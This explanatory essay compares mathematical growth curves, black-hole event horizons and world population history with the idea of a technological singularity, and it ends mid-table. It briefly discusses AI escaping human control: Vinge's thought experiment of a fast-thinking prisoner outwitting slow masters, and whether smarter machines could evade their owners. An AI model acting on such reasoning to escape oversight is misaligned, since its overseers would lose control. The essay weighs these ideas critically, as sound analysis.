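# Is long-run growth in GDP and population a fair comparison for a technological singularity?

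## Growth curves, singularities and event horizons

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would follow if artificial intelligence began to improve itself ever faster. World population and economic output have grown at unprecedented rates for two centuries, yet most people would not call the result a singularity. Whether the two are fairly compared depends on what kind of growth each involves, and on what "singularity", a term first used in mathematics and physics, means when people apply it to history.

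### Four growth curves

Absolute growth is the amount a quantity gains in a given time. Relative growth is that gain as a percentage of the starting quantity. A town that grows from 1,000 people to 1,100 in a year has an absolute growth of 100 people and a relative growth of 10%. If it adds another 100 people the next year, its absolute growth is unchanged but its relative growth falls to about 9%. Economists and demographers nearly always mean relative growth when they say "growth rate" without qualification. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) also treats this as the normal usage in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, so a rise from 1 unit of intelligence to 2 is the same growth as a rise from 2 to 4.

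Most of what follows uses four growth curves. Let x be the quantity, x₀ its starting value, t the time in years, and dx/dt the absolute growth at a given moment.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year:

dx/dt = b, which gives x = x₀ + b·t

Its growth rate falls all the time, because the same gain is a smaller and smaller share of the total.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. With g for the growth rate, and exp for the number 2.718… raised to the power in brackets,

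dx/dt = g·x, which gives x = x₀·exp(g·t)

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year has a constant doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, in years. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years.

In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. In the simplest version a doubling of the quantity also doubles its growth rate:

dx/dt = a·x², which gives x = x₀ / (1 − g₀·t)

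where g₀ = a·x₀ is the growth rate at the start. The bottom of that fraction shrinks to zero when t reaches 1/g₀, and the curve shoots up to infinity at that date.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)·exp(−r·t))

While x is much smaller than K, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both approach zero. The resulting curve is a flattened S.

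The table follows a quantity along each curve, starting at 100 and growing at first by 3% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 130 | 134 | 135 | 143 |
| 20 | 160 | 178 | 182 | 250 |
| 30 | 190 | 232 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 33 | 199 | 250 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 250 | 370 | 448 | none |
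| 100 | 400 | 757 | 2,009 | none |
| 200 | 700 | 989 | 40,343 | none |

After ten years the logistic and exponential columns differ by less than 1%, well within the error of most historical statistics. The logistic curve reaches its steepest point only in year 66, at half its ceiling, and the early decades show little sign of the coming slowdown. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, commented that many natural processes that look exponential are in fact logistic, and that the bend is almost impossible to predict until it is close. Thorstad has the same worry about projecting fast growth forward. Forecasting that growth won't explode is also difficult. The hyperbolic column is only 6% ahead of the exponential one after ten years, so a short run of data that fits steady growth may also fit growth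 that is about to explode.

Exponential growth causes the most confusion because it accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. In the table, the exponential quantity gains about 3 units in its first year and about 59 in its hundredth. Its yearly gains keep rising without end, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad notes that exponential growth is "accelerating" only in the weaker, absolute sense. This matters a good deal for the comparison with economic output, where steady percentage growth is the familiar pattern.

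How fast exponential growth feels depends almost entirely on the rate. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 349 years. A quantity that doubles every two years gets there in 20, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Thorstad uses both figures to argue that even exponential growth is often too slow for what believers in a singularity have in mind. Felten makes a related point with a bank account that earns 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double and startles no one. He finds the rate of growth in computing remarkable. Capacity that doubles every 18 months for roughly fifty years doubles about 33 times, a roughly ten-billion-fold rise.

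### Accelerating and accelerated growth

People can misunderstand each other if they confuse accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising, with accelerated growth, whose rate has risen and may then stay at the higher level.

In the discussion under Riley Harris's *summary against the singularity hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, one participant cited economic models in which AI raises growth to as much as ten times the rate of today's leading economies. The participant added that growth of 10% a year has already happened, for instance in China in the 2000s. A defender of the paper replied that the singularity hypothesis is a claim that the growth rate keeps rising, whereas growth of 10% a year is exponential, with a constant rate, even if reaching it requires a jump from a lower one.

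The defender is right about the definition, but the distinction has little bearing on how much life would change. If an economy's growth rate jumped from 3% a year to 30% and stayed there, its growth would no longer be accelerating in the relative sense after the jump. Yet the economy would double every 2.6 years and grow a thousandfold in 26, faster than any national economy has grown over such a period. If the growth rate instead rose from 0.01% to 0.02% over a thousand years, growth would be accelerating, but hardly anyone alive at the time would notice.

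### The date at which hyperbolic growth becomes infinite

The simple hyperbolic curve belongs to a wider family:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^e. The exponent e measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the quantity. If e is zero, the growth rate is the constant a, and the curve is exponential. If e is 1, doubling the quantity doubles the growth rate. If e is 0.5, doubling the quantity raises the growth rate by about 41%.

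For any e above zero, the date of infinity follows in three steps. First, collect the terms in x on one side:

x^(−1−e) dx = a dt

Next, integrate from the start, when the quantity is x₀, to time t:

(x₀^(−e) − x^(−e)) / e = a·t

Then solve for x, writing g₀ = a·x₀^e for the growth rate at the start:

x = x₀·(1 − e·g₀·t)^(−1/e)

The bracket falls to zero, and x becomes infinite, at

t = 1 / (e × g₀)

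With e = 1 and a starting growth rate of 3% a year, the curve reaches its singularity after 1/0.03, or about 33, years. The exponent matters as much as the starting rate. With e = 0.5 the wait is 67 years, and with e = 0.1 it is 333. A small error in e when fitting such a curve to historical data can therefore put the predicted date off by generations.

A quantity can double infinitely many times in a finite period if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With e = 1 and initial growth of 3% a year, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3, the third 4.2, and so on. These intervals add up to 33.3 years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. An exponential curve growing at 3% a year takes 23 years for every doubling, so it never reaches infinity.

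On the curve with e = 1, the growth rate at any moment is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so most of the increase comes late. Starting from 3%, the rate takes half of the remaining time to reach 6%. It reaches 30% with a little over three years left and 300% with four months left.

A finite-time singularity is the date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. No population can have infinitely many members and no economy can produce infinitely many goods, so growth must slow before that date and the equation must stop being true. The equation can't be used to predict when this will happen, and the quantity might level off after one more doubling or after thirty.

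Some accelerating curves don't have such a date either. If the growth rate started at 3% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year forever, the quantity in the table would reach about 300,000 after a century, far above the exponential column, but it would be finite in every year. Felten makes the general point that faster-than-exponential growth is necessary for a literal singularity but not sufficient. The doubling time must also shrink to zero within a finite time.

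### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. The standard example is 1/x, which is undefined only at x = 0 and grows without limit in magnitude as x approaches 0. The hyperbolic curve ends in a singularity of this kind. We can draw conclusions about the physical world from it only after showing that the function describes the world right up to that point.

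In physics, a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime, the combined space and time of Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory predicts one at the centre of a black hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) reports that specialists still disagree over the definition. By the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular, roughly, if it contains a path that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. Popular accounts less carefully describe a singularity as a point of zero volume and infinite density. Many physicists take singularities as a sign that general relativity has reached the limit of what it can describe, while others hope that real singularities exist and will show them new physics. The infinity in a growth equation is likewise a sign that the equation has reached the limit of what it can describe.

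Felten describes the technological singularity as a notional moment when technological change becomes so rapid that people have no hope of understanding its implications. He credits the writer Vernor Vinge with first applying the mathematical term to it. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence. Some advocates, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model is hyperbolic, do write equations that contain one. Others use the word loosely, for a change so large that the old expectations no longer apply.

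That looser use often draws on a black hole's event horizon, which is a separate place from the singularity and has quite different properties. Felten mentions the idea of a "cultural event horizon" beyond which humanity becomes something unpredictable. Thorstad, in a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, likened the break in history to crossing the event horizon.

### The event horizon

A rocket must leave the surface of the Earth at about 11 kilometres per second to escape without further thrust. From the surface of the Sun, it would need 618 kilometres per second. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, a chapter of an astronomy textbook, explains black holes with a thought experiment in which the Sun is squeezed into a smaller and smaller ball. Its mass stays the same, but its surface moves closer to the centre, so gravity at the surface gets stronger and the speed needed to escape rises.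 At a radius of about 3 kilometres, that speed reaches the speed of light.

This critical size is the Schwarzschild radius, after the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild:

R = 2GM/c²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and c the speed of light. For the Earth, R is about a centimetre. Because R is proportional to M, the object at the centre of the Milky Way, with about 4 million times the mass of the Sun, has a radius of about 12 million kilometres.

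A very large black hole can form from matter of ordinary density. Doubling the mass doubles the radius and increases the volume inside it eightfold, so the average density required falls to a quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ball of ordinary water with a couple of hundred million times the mass of the Sun. It would already lie within its own Schwarzschild radius, though it would later collapse to enormous densities.

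A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape. If the black hole has no electric charge and does not rotate, the horizon lies at the Schwarzschild radius. Under Newton's theory of gravity, a rocket with strong enough engines could escape from so dense a body by firing them continuously. Under relativity it could not, because nothing can travel faster than light, and inside the horizon even light moves inward. Every path open to a traveller there leads towards the centre, and she can no more avoid it than she can avoid moving forward in time. Events inside the horizon therefore cannot affect anything outside it.

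Crossing the horizon can be uneventful for the traveller, since no wall or surface marks it. To someone watching from a safe distance, she seems to slow down and freeze just above the horizon while her light reddens and fades. But her own watch runs normally, and she crosses at a definite moment, the last at which a light signal from her could still escape.

The early equations suggested otherwise, because one term becomes infinite at the horizon in the coordinates that Schwarzschild's solution uses. No change of coordinates removed that infinity completely until 1958. According to LibreTexts, an online library of textbooks, the infinity came from the coordinates alone. Longitude similarly has no definite value at the North Pole, although the ice there is ordinary. The forces on a falling body are finite at the horizon.

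Finite forces can still kill someone falling into a black hole. If she falls feet first, gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head, and the difference stretches her body. Near a black hole of a few solar masses, this stretching tears her apart before she reaches the horizon. For black holes with billions of times the Sun's mass, as Lumen Learning explains, the stretching becomes significant only after she crosses the horizon, so she passes the point of no return unharmed and without noticing.

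Someone crossing a black hole's event horizon cannot locate it with local measurements, however good her instruments are. The horizon's position depends on the whole future of the spacetime, including how much matter will later fall into the hole, so only someone who knew that future could work out where it is.

The end of a hyperbolic growth curve resembles the centre of a black hole, where there is an infinity of sorts. The edge of a black hole is a point of no return, and a traveller can cross the edge of the largest ones while everything near her still looks normal. An irreversible loss of control resembles crossing that edge, and it could in principle happen while every growth rate was modest.

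### The three parts of the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad takes his statement of the singularity hypothesis from Eden and colleagues' 2012 anthology. Under a hypothesis of this kind, a specified quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

The growing quantity can vary. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad gave intelligence and GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year) as examples. He focuses on the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to grow by recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to design and build a better one. The statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward in the 1960s. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine,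 and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

For the second of the three parts, Thorstad writes "accelerated growth", but his discussion makes clear that he means accelerating growth, and he corrected himself on this point in the interview. He also acknowledges that some authors, including the philosopher David Chalmers, model the explosion with an exponential curve, although most prefer a faster one, usually hyperbolic. Whichever curve they choose, the growth must continue until the discontinuity arrives, so a burst that fades after two or three doublings does not satisfy the hypothesis as Thorstad states it.

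In this debate, "discontinuity" means a fundamental break in human history, after which humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents. The word is the one most likely to mislead a reader with some mathematics, because a discontinuity in a graph is a gap or a jump. None of the four curves has one while it grows, and even the hyperbolic curve is smooth until its final date. The historical break might be welcome, if for instance machines could copy human minds into digital form, or it might be fatal. Advocates usually have in mind machines far beyond the human level. Loosemore and Goertzel, two contributors to the 2012 anthology, set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence, and Chalmers considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

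Not everyone accepts such a demanding definition. One participant in the discussion under Harris's summary would call it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold within a decade, even with humans still safely in charge. Thorstad regards such weaker versions as different claims that need a separate discussion. This definition is much weaker because an economy could meet it by growing at a constant rate of about 26% a year for ten years, without any further acceleration.

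## The event horizon comparison and the objections to it

Most writers on the singularity mean more than rapid change. They describe a point in history that people cannot see past or cannot return from, like the event horizon of a black hole. A test such as tenfold economic growth in a decade does not depend on this comparison.

### From von Neumann to Altman

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This is Ulam's paraphrase, so von Neumann may have put it differently.

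"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. A function grows without limit near an ordinary blow-up, such as that of 1/x at zero. Near an essential singularity, it varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any region around the point, however small. It is unclear whether either man meant the term in this exact sense. If they did, it suggests an unpredictable future more than one in which some quantity becomes infinite.

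Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam's report and then changed the idea. He thought von Neumann had normal technical progress in mind, but Vinge saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Two centuries of rising output might therefore qualify as a singularity in von Neumann's sense, but not in Vinge's, however steep the curve became.

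Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He illustrated its approach with science-fiction writers, who could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead but now felt "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. He also called the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Later writers often treat failing to foresee a change and failing to control it as the same failure, though either can happen without the other.

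In *The Singularity*, the writer Stewart Brand (1999) explained how a collapsing star forms a black hole and wrote that people already treated events beyond the "imagined event horizon" as unknowable. He compared the stretching of a body falling into a black hole to a strain that might pull society apart, as some people followed new technology over the horizon and out of sight while others lagged behind. Brand quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the singularity. Hawking was describing the centre of a black hole, but Brand placed the loss of foresight at the event horizon.

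By 2005 Vinge was explaining the word "singularity" more cautiously. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite. For example, a line with a sharp corner has a finite height everywhere but no definite slope at the corner. He also drew on the idea in physics of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He suggested that the closest precedent might be the rise of humans among the animals, and he allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting years, with people disagreeing about when it began and ended.

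In the same year the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that the change would look like a rupture to people with today's understanding, but that mathematically, growth would remain finite and exponential throughout. One of his own charts, which plots the milestones of evolution and technology, fits this description badly because its best-fitting curve is hyperbolic, with a singularity in 2029.

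Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and he thought that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back.

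Altman is right that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, but it looks that way from every point. At a steady 3% a year, the level is always about twenty times what it was a century earlier and about a twentieth of what it will be a century later. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that we have passed an event horizon, and that claim needs other evidence.

Altman's event horizon seems to be the point at which AI tools began to help researchers build better AI. He called this help "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help. Fortune (2025) likewise took his horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to Altman's reassuring tone because he thought by default things would not be fine.

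Altman also proposed that developers first make sure that AI systems reliably act on what people want in the long term, and then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) cheap and widely available. This plan makes sense only if people can still influence the result. Altman's horizon is apparently a point after which the takeoff continues but people can still steer it, which is much milder than the horizon of a black hole.

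### Thorstad's argument from population growth

Thorstad brought up the event horizon to defend the word "sustained". In the discussion under Harris's *Summary*, a reader asked why the singularity hypothesis had to involve a sustained period of accelerating growth, and whether that meant five years or a hundred. The reader saw no need for an intelligence explosion to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that the requirement comes from the claim of a discontinuity. His argument can be set out like this:

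1. A singularity is a break in history comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole.
2. Accelerating growth that soon ends leads to something like the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000.
3. The result of that growth was impressive, but it was hardly a break of this kind.
4. So accelerating growth that soon ends does not produce a singularity.
5. The only way to do without sustained growth is to suppose one or a few sudden leaps towards superintelligence.
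6. So the singularity hypothesis needs either sustained growth or sudden leaps.

Thorstad added that sudden leaps are harder to defend. Arguing for them also means giving up the traditional reason for expecting a singularity, that AI systems would improve themselves step by step.

Few people would call population growth a singularity, so the argument depends mostly on whether other short bursts of growth would resemble population growth. "Short" could mean a few years or a few doublings. On the simple hyperbolic curve that starts at 3% a year, the quantity grows a thousandfold in the last year before the singularity, so a burst that is short in years can still be very large. World population grew only about sixfold in two hundred years.

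In his paper, Thorstad requires high growth rates to continue while intelligence rises by many factors of ten, so his condition concerns how much intelligence grows. An explosion lasting a few days could meet it if the doublings came fast enough. To this extent, he and the reader were discussing different things. Population growth is a good example of acceleration that ended after a small number of doublings, but we can learn little from it about how long an explosion has to last.

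A harder problem for the argument is that the effect of growth may depend on where it starts. If the Sun were compressed from a radius of 700,000 kilometres to 4 kilometres, a factor of 175,000, no event horizon would form. Halving the radius from there to 2 kilometres would produce one, because the critical radius is 3 kilometres. If machine intelligence has a comparable threshold, a modest amount of growth could cross it.

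Thorstad can reply that the advocates themselves set the threshold far above the human level, and reaching it would take a lot of growth. This is a fair reply to those advocates, but it doesn't show that people would keep control of their future until machines were that far ahead.

Machines might also overtake people through numbers. Another commenter on Harris's *Summary* argued that AI could supply vastly more effective intellectual labour than humanity does, even if no single system were vastly more intelligent than a person. If so, growth in a population of AI workers could have effects that human population growth never had, because the added workers would not be human.

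### The reply that control can be lost on a smooth curve

The reader who had questioned the word "sustained" wrote back with a different account of the break. On this view, it comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate, and what happens after that is almost entirely unforeseeable. The reader then asked Thorstad to imagine that machine intelligence passes the human level and grows exponentially for another 200 years. The reader thought humanity would surely have crossed an event horizon by then, and asked where on the curve the crossing would come if not.

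The 200-year example is a weaker objection to Thorstad than it looks, because two centuries of exponential growth are a sustained period of growth, which is what he asks for. The result also depends heavily on the rate. At 2% a year, intelligence would rise about fiftyfold in 200 years, but if it doubled every two years, it would rise by a factor of about 10³⁰. The example does show that the growth rate need not keep rising, since a quantity growing at a constant rate can pass any finite threshold if the growth lasts long enough.

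Thorstad has more trouble with the question of where the crossing comes. An exponential curve has no kink at the human level or anywhere else, so if control passes from people to machines at some point, the curve will look the same just before and just after. This need not defeat his argument, since he claims that short-lived growth doesn't go far enough, not that smooth growth is harmless. But anyone who is reassured by a smooth curve, as Altman seems to be, needs a separate reason to think that people will stay in charge.

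Being outsmarted may be far from losing control, though the reader treats the two as a single event. A patient can dismiss a surgeon who knows far more about medicine, and a company's owners can overrule its engineers. To connect the two, an advocate has to show that a more intelligent system could escape its less intelligent owners' control.

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman devices and safely examine and use what they produced. In it, you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you and control your access to the outside. You could plan for three years in about a minute and a half of their time, and Vinge had little doubt that you would find a way out. The story makes escape plausible, but it rests on intuition, not measurement. A prisoner who thinks fast can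 still act only as fast as the outside world allows, and the masters may have designed the house to hold fast thinkers.

Vinge's second argument does not involve escape. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome. This argument would apply equally to slow and fast change, and it might also apply to much of past economic growth, which did not require superhuman intelligence.

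### Where the comparison with black holes holds and where it fails

A traveller can cross the event horizon of a large black hole without noticing. In the same way, humanity could cross a horizon while growth stays smooth and daily routines go on as before. Altman remarks that the approach to superintelligence has so far been less weird than it seems it should be, but this is weak evidence about whether humanity has crossed one.

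Fast growth also doesn't show that there is a horizon. Under good laboratory conditions, some bacteria double every twenty minutes. In ten hours they double thirty times and multiply a billionfold, which is far faster than any growth in economic history. Yet a biologist can predict roughly how the growth will end, because the food will run out, and can slow it at any time by refrigerating the dish.

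The event horizon comparison works best for the idea of a point of no return. A society might pass a point after which it could no longer undo a change, without anyone noticing at the time. It might be impossible to date the crossing until much later, just as the position of a real event horizon depends on future events. But for the comparison to hold, people must also lose the power to choose among outcomes that still matter to them. The invention of writing doesn't meet this condition, because although nobody can undo it, people went on choosing how to use it.

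The "no view beyond" part of the comparison is weaker. An event horizon prevents outsiders from receiving signals from inside, but they can still predict what happens there because general relativity applies on both sides. Physicists can calculate, for example, that a traveller who crossed the horizon of a non-rotating black hole of 4 million solar masses would reach the centre within about a minute. Prediction fails at the singularity itself, where the theory stops working. Vinge's opaque wall is therefore more like the singularity than the horizon, though the horizon is still the better match for the loss of control.

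People predict the future using models of how the world works, since they never receive signals from it. These models fail when the world changes in ways they left out, so people before the singularity lack a reliable model of what comes after. Those who live through the change will be able to look around and see what life is like, as the falling traveller can.

Other features of an event horizon do not carry over. The Schwarzschild formula gives the size of a black hole's horizon from its mass, but nobody has a formula for how much intelligence or output would put society past a comparable point. Inside a black hole every path leads to the centre, whereas a society that had lost control to machines might flourish, suffer or eventually regain control. The laws of physics also make the horizon an absolute boundary, while control over a technology is a matter of degree. Some people may keep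 control while others lose it, and intervening may get harder for decades before it is no longer feasible.

### Felten's objection to a literal singularity

In his Princeton CITP post, Felten took "singularity" in its mathematical sense, which requires growth faster than any exponential. He said that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows that way over time, so he found it hard to see how the AI singularity could be a true mathematical one.

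Some of Felten's readers thought that he had refuted something few people believe. Michael Morehouse wrote that nobody had ever meant the word "singularity" to imply an actual black hole either. Marcelo Lima understood the singularity as the point at which machines surpass humans and can go on to build better machines, at whatever speed. Vinge had similarly explained that nothing need become infinite. The absence of a literal infinity is not an objection to this looser idea. Felten told Lima that he would discuss other definitions in later posts.

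His claim that faster-than-exponential growth is almost unknown is also open to dispute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that most measures of human output have grown that way over the long run.

Some newer mathematics nevertheless supports Felten's main conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes. Growth can become infinite only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, so infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest.

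A small example shows why. Suppose that each generation of AI takes a year to build the next. The first makes a system twice as capable, the next makes one that is four times as capable again, the next adds a factor of eight, and so on. After n years, capability has risen by a factor of

2 × 4 × 8 × … × 2ⁿ = 2^(n(n+1)/2)

After ten years this is 2⁵⁵, or about 36 million billion. The growth rate rises every year, so the total grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date because only a finite number of generations fit into a finite time. The total could reach infinity by some date only if the generations became shorter without limit.

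The example supports Felten's mathematical point but does little to support his scepticism about AI, because people facing a 36-million-billionfold increase in ten years would have little reason to care that the curve never became infinite.

### A trilemma about the word "singularity"

A broader objection is that the concept should be dropped altogether, because it fails whether the word "singularity" is literal, metaphorical or meaningless. If it is literal, it names something that exists in equations but probably never in nature. If it is metaphorical, the available data can't establish the hypothesis. If it is meaningless, so is the claim that a singularity will happen.

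Water going down a drain illustrates the literal option. Its speed is roughly a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the centre. No water moves infinitely fast, so the infinity only shows where the formula stops applying, as it does in a growth equation.

The best reply is that the whirlpool is real, and the formula describes the water reasonably well over a range of distances. The speed does rise sharply towards the middle before other effects take over. Chalmers holds a similar view of AI. He accepts that physical limits would stop the growth of intelligence before it became infinite, but thinks that machines might first go far beyond human levels in a short time. He doesn't have to choose between the literal and the metaphorical meaning, although the trilemma's defender says he must, because "Machine intelligence will rise a thousandfold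 in ten years" is a literal claim that doesn't involve infinity.

The metaphorical option has more substance. Believers often argue that exponential trends in computing, such as the number of transistors on a chip, will continue until they transform society. But the early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential curve. The trilemma's defender also appeals to a natural law of logistic growth, under which every growth process eventually levels off. On that view, an exception for technology would need a special justification.

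It is hard to deny that growth must level off somewhere, but the law doesn't determine where. A logistic curve with a ceiling a million times above today's level would allow for twenty more doublings. People who fit such curves to data also tend to set the ceiling too low, as Theodore Modis, a leading advocate of S-curves, has conceded. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the trend as proof, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false, since data that fit two curves equally well give no reason to prefer the slower one.

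Evidence could count against Vinge's version of the singularity, so it is wrong to call it meaningless in the sense that no evidence could. His predictions are loose, but he gave a range of dates and described what people would see if he was mistaken. Hardware improvements would level off because nobody could automate the design work, and computers would be very powerful but never "wake up". He thought people might remember this outcome as both a golden age and the end of progress.

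None of the three replies resolves the complaint about loose language. Writers have used "singularity" to mean an infinite rate of improvement, machines that surpass people, and tenfold economic growth, and the economist Robin Hanson extends it to farming and industry. Someone can defend the claim using one meaning and then draw conclusions that depend on another. The trilemma's defender grants that superhuman machines might arrive whether or not the concept makes sense. If so, writers would lose little by dropping the word and asking more specific questions about each case of growth.

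### Four tests for a period of growth

The disputes above come down to four such questions, two about the shape of the growth curve and two about the people who live through the growth.

The rate test is whether the growth rate itself rises. It comes from the claim that growth accelerates, which would show up as shrinking doubling times. An economy that doubled every month would fail because its growth rate would be constant, and one that moved from a steady rate to a higher steady rate would pass only while its rate was rising.

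The extent test measures how many factors of ten a quantity grows by before it slows down, calculated as the base-10 logarithm of the final amount divided by the starting amount. This is the strongest part of Thorstad's argument, since acceleration that ends after two or three doublings may not change very much. A sixfold rise scores about 0.8, below Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum of two to three for a singularity. A high score is not enough to establish a singularity either, since computing capacity has grown by about ten factors of ten on Felten's figures and most people do not think they have lived through one.

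The foresight test is whether people beforehand could have described life afterwards. It captures Vinge's idea of a wall beyond which the future is unknowable, but it needs a time limit. Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at modern work and concludes that people have fake jobs. Over a thousand years, though, nearly any society would become hard to predict, even with slow growth. The writers Vinge described were troubled because the unknowable part of the future had moved so close, so a fair test should cover about one lifetime. It should also require only the broad outlines of life, since nobody can foresee every invention.

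The control test is whether people could still stop or steer the change. They may be able to steer a change that they can't stop, as in Altman's essay. Vinge, too, thought that nobody could prevent the singularity but that people had some freedom to set its starting conditions. It also matters whether people are unable to act or just unable to agree. A thousand competing firms may produce an outcome that none of them chose, although a government could still change it with a law.

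Slow growth helps with foresight more reliably than with control. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes a gradual, exponential takeoff in which a revolution is obviously under way before the situation gets desperate. People would have time to test systems slightly below the human level and to get governments involved. But he also expects the process to be muddled and hard to control, because the outcome would depend on political and economic competition among many parties. Applying the control test therefore requires identifying who could have acted, and until when.

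## World population since 1800

Thorstad chose world population as his example of growth that accelerates for a while and then slows. It grew from about 1 billion people in 1800 to about 8.3 billion now. The population record is good enough to show how growth accelerated, when it stopped accelerating and why.

### Fewer than three doublings by 2000

The table's figure for 1800 comes from Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). Thorstad gives the figure for 1900. The rest are United Nations estimates, the last taken from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The growth rates are yearly averages calculated from these rounded totals.

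| Year | Population (billions) | Average growth rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.0 | |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| 1975 | 4.1 | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 1.1% |

Between 1800 and 2000, the world population rose about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. This was still far faster than any earlier growth. From 10,000 BCE to 1700, the population grew by an average of about 0.04% a year, a rate at which it takes about 1,700 years to double.

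The population growth rate peaked in about 1963, at a little over 2% a year, and has since fallen to 0.83%. The table does not show this peak because it averages growth over long periods. The years from 1975 to 2000 have the highest average only because the previous period includes two world wars and several slow decades as well as the peak.

The time world population took to double fell for centuries, then stopped falling. The rise from 0.25 to 0.5 billion took nearly seven centuries and ended in the middle of the 16th century. The next doubling took about 250 years, the one after that about 120, and the one from 2 billion in 1927 to 4 billion in 1974 took 47. These times are close to those on the simplest hyperbolic curve, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. But the doubling from 4 to 8 billion, between 1974 and 2022, took 48 years. On the UN projections that Our World in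 Data uses, a doubling that ends in the 2080s will have taken about a century.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

Crowding eventually slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle or bacteria in a dish, usually producing a logistic curve. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then make a more effective coalition, live better and grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer later built a model on a similar link, between population and ideas.

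In symbols, with N for the number of people and a for the growth rate:

dN/dt = a·N, where a = a₀·N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k must be estimated from data. The model belongs to the same hyperbolic family as before, with 1/k in place of the exponent e, so N becomes infinite at a date t₀. At any earlier time t, the growth rate is k / (t₀ − t).

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day. They chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible and obtained

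N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population on this curve doubles whenever the time left before t₀ halves.

The number 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming an exact day was a joke. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *The magician of BCL* (2020), an alumni profile in which a former colleague remembers him as a performer who liked to mislead an audience before surprising it. Science News covered the paper fifteen days after it came out, under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

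The date has now passed. The table compares the equation with the real totals.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
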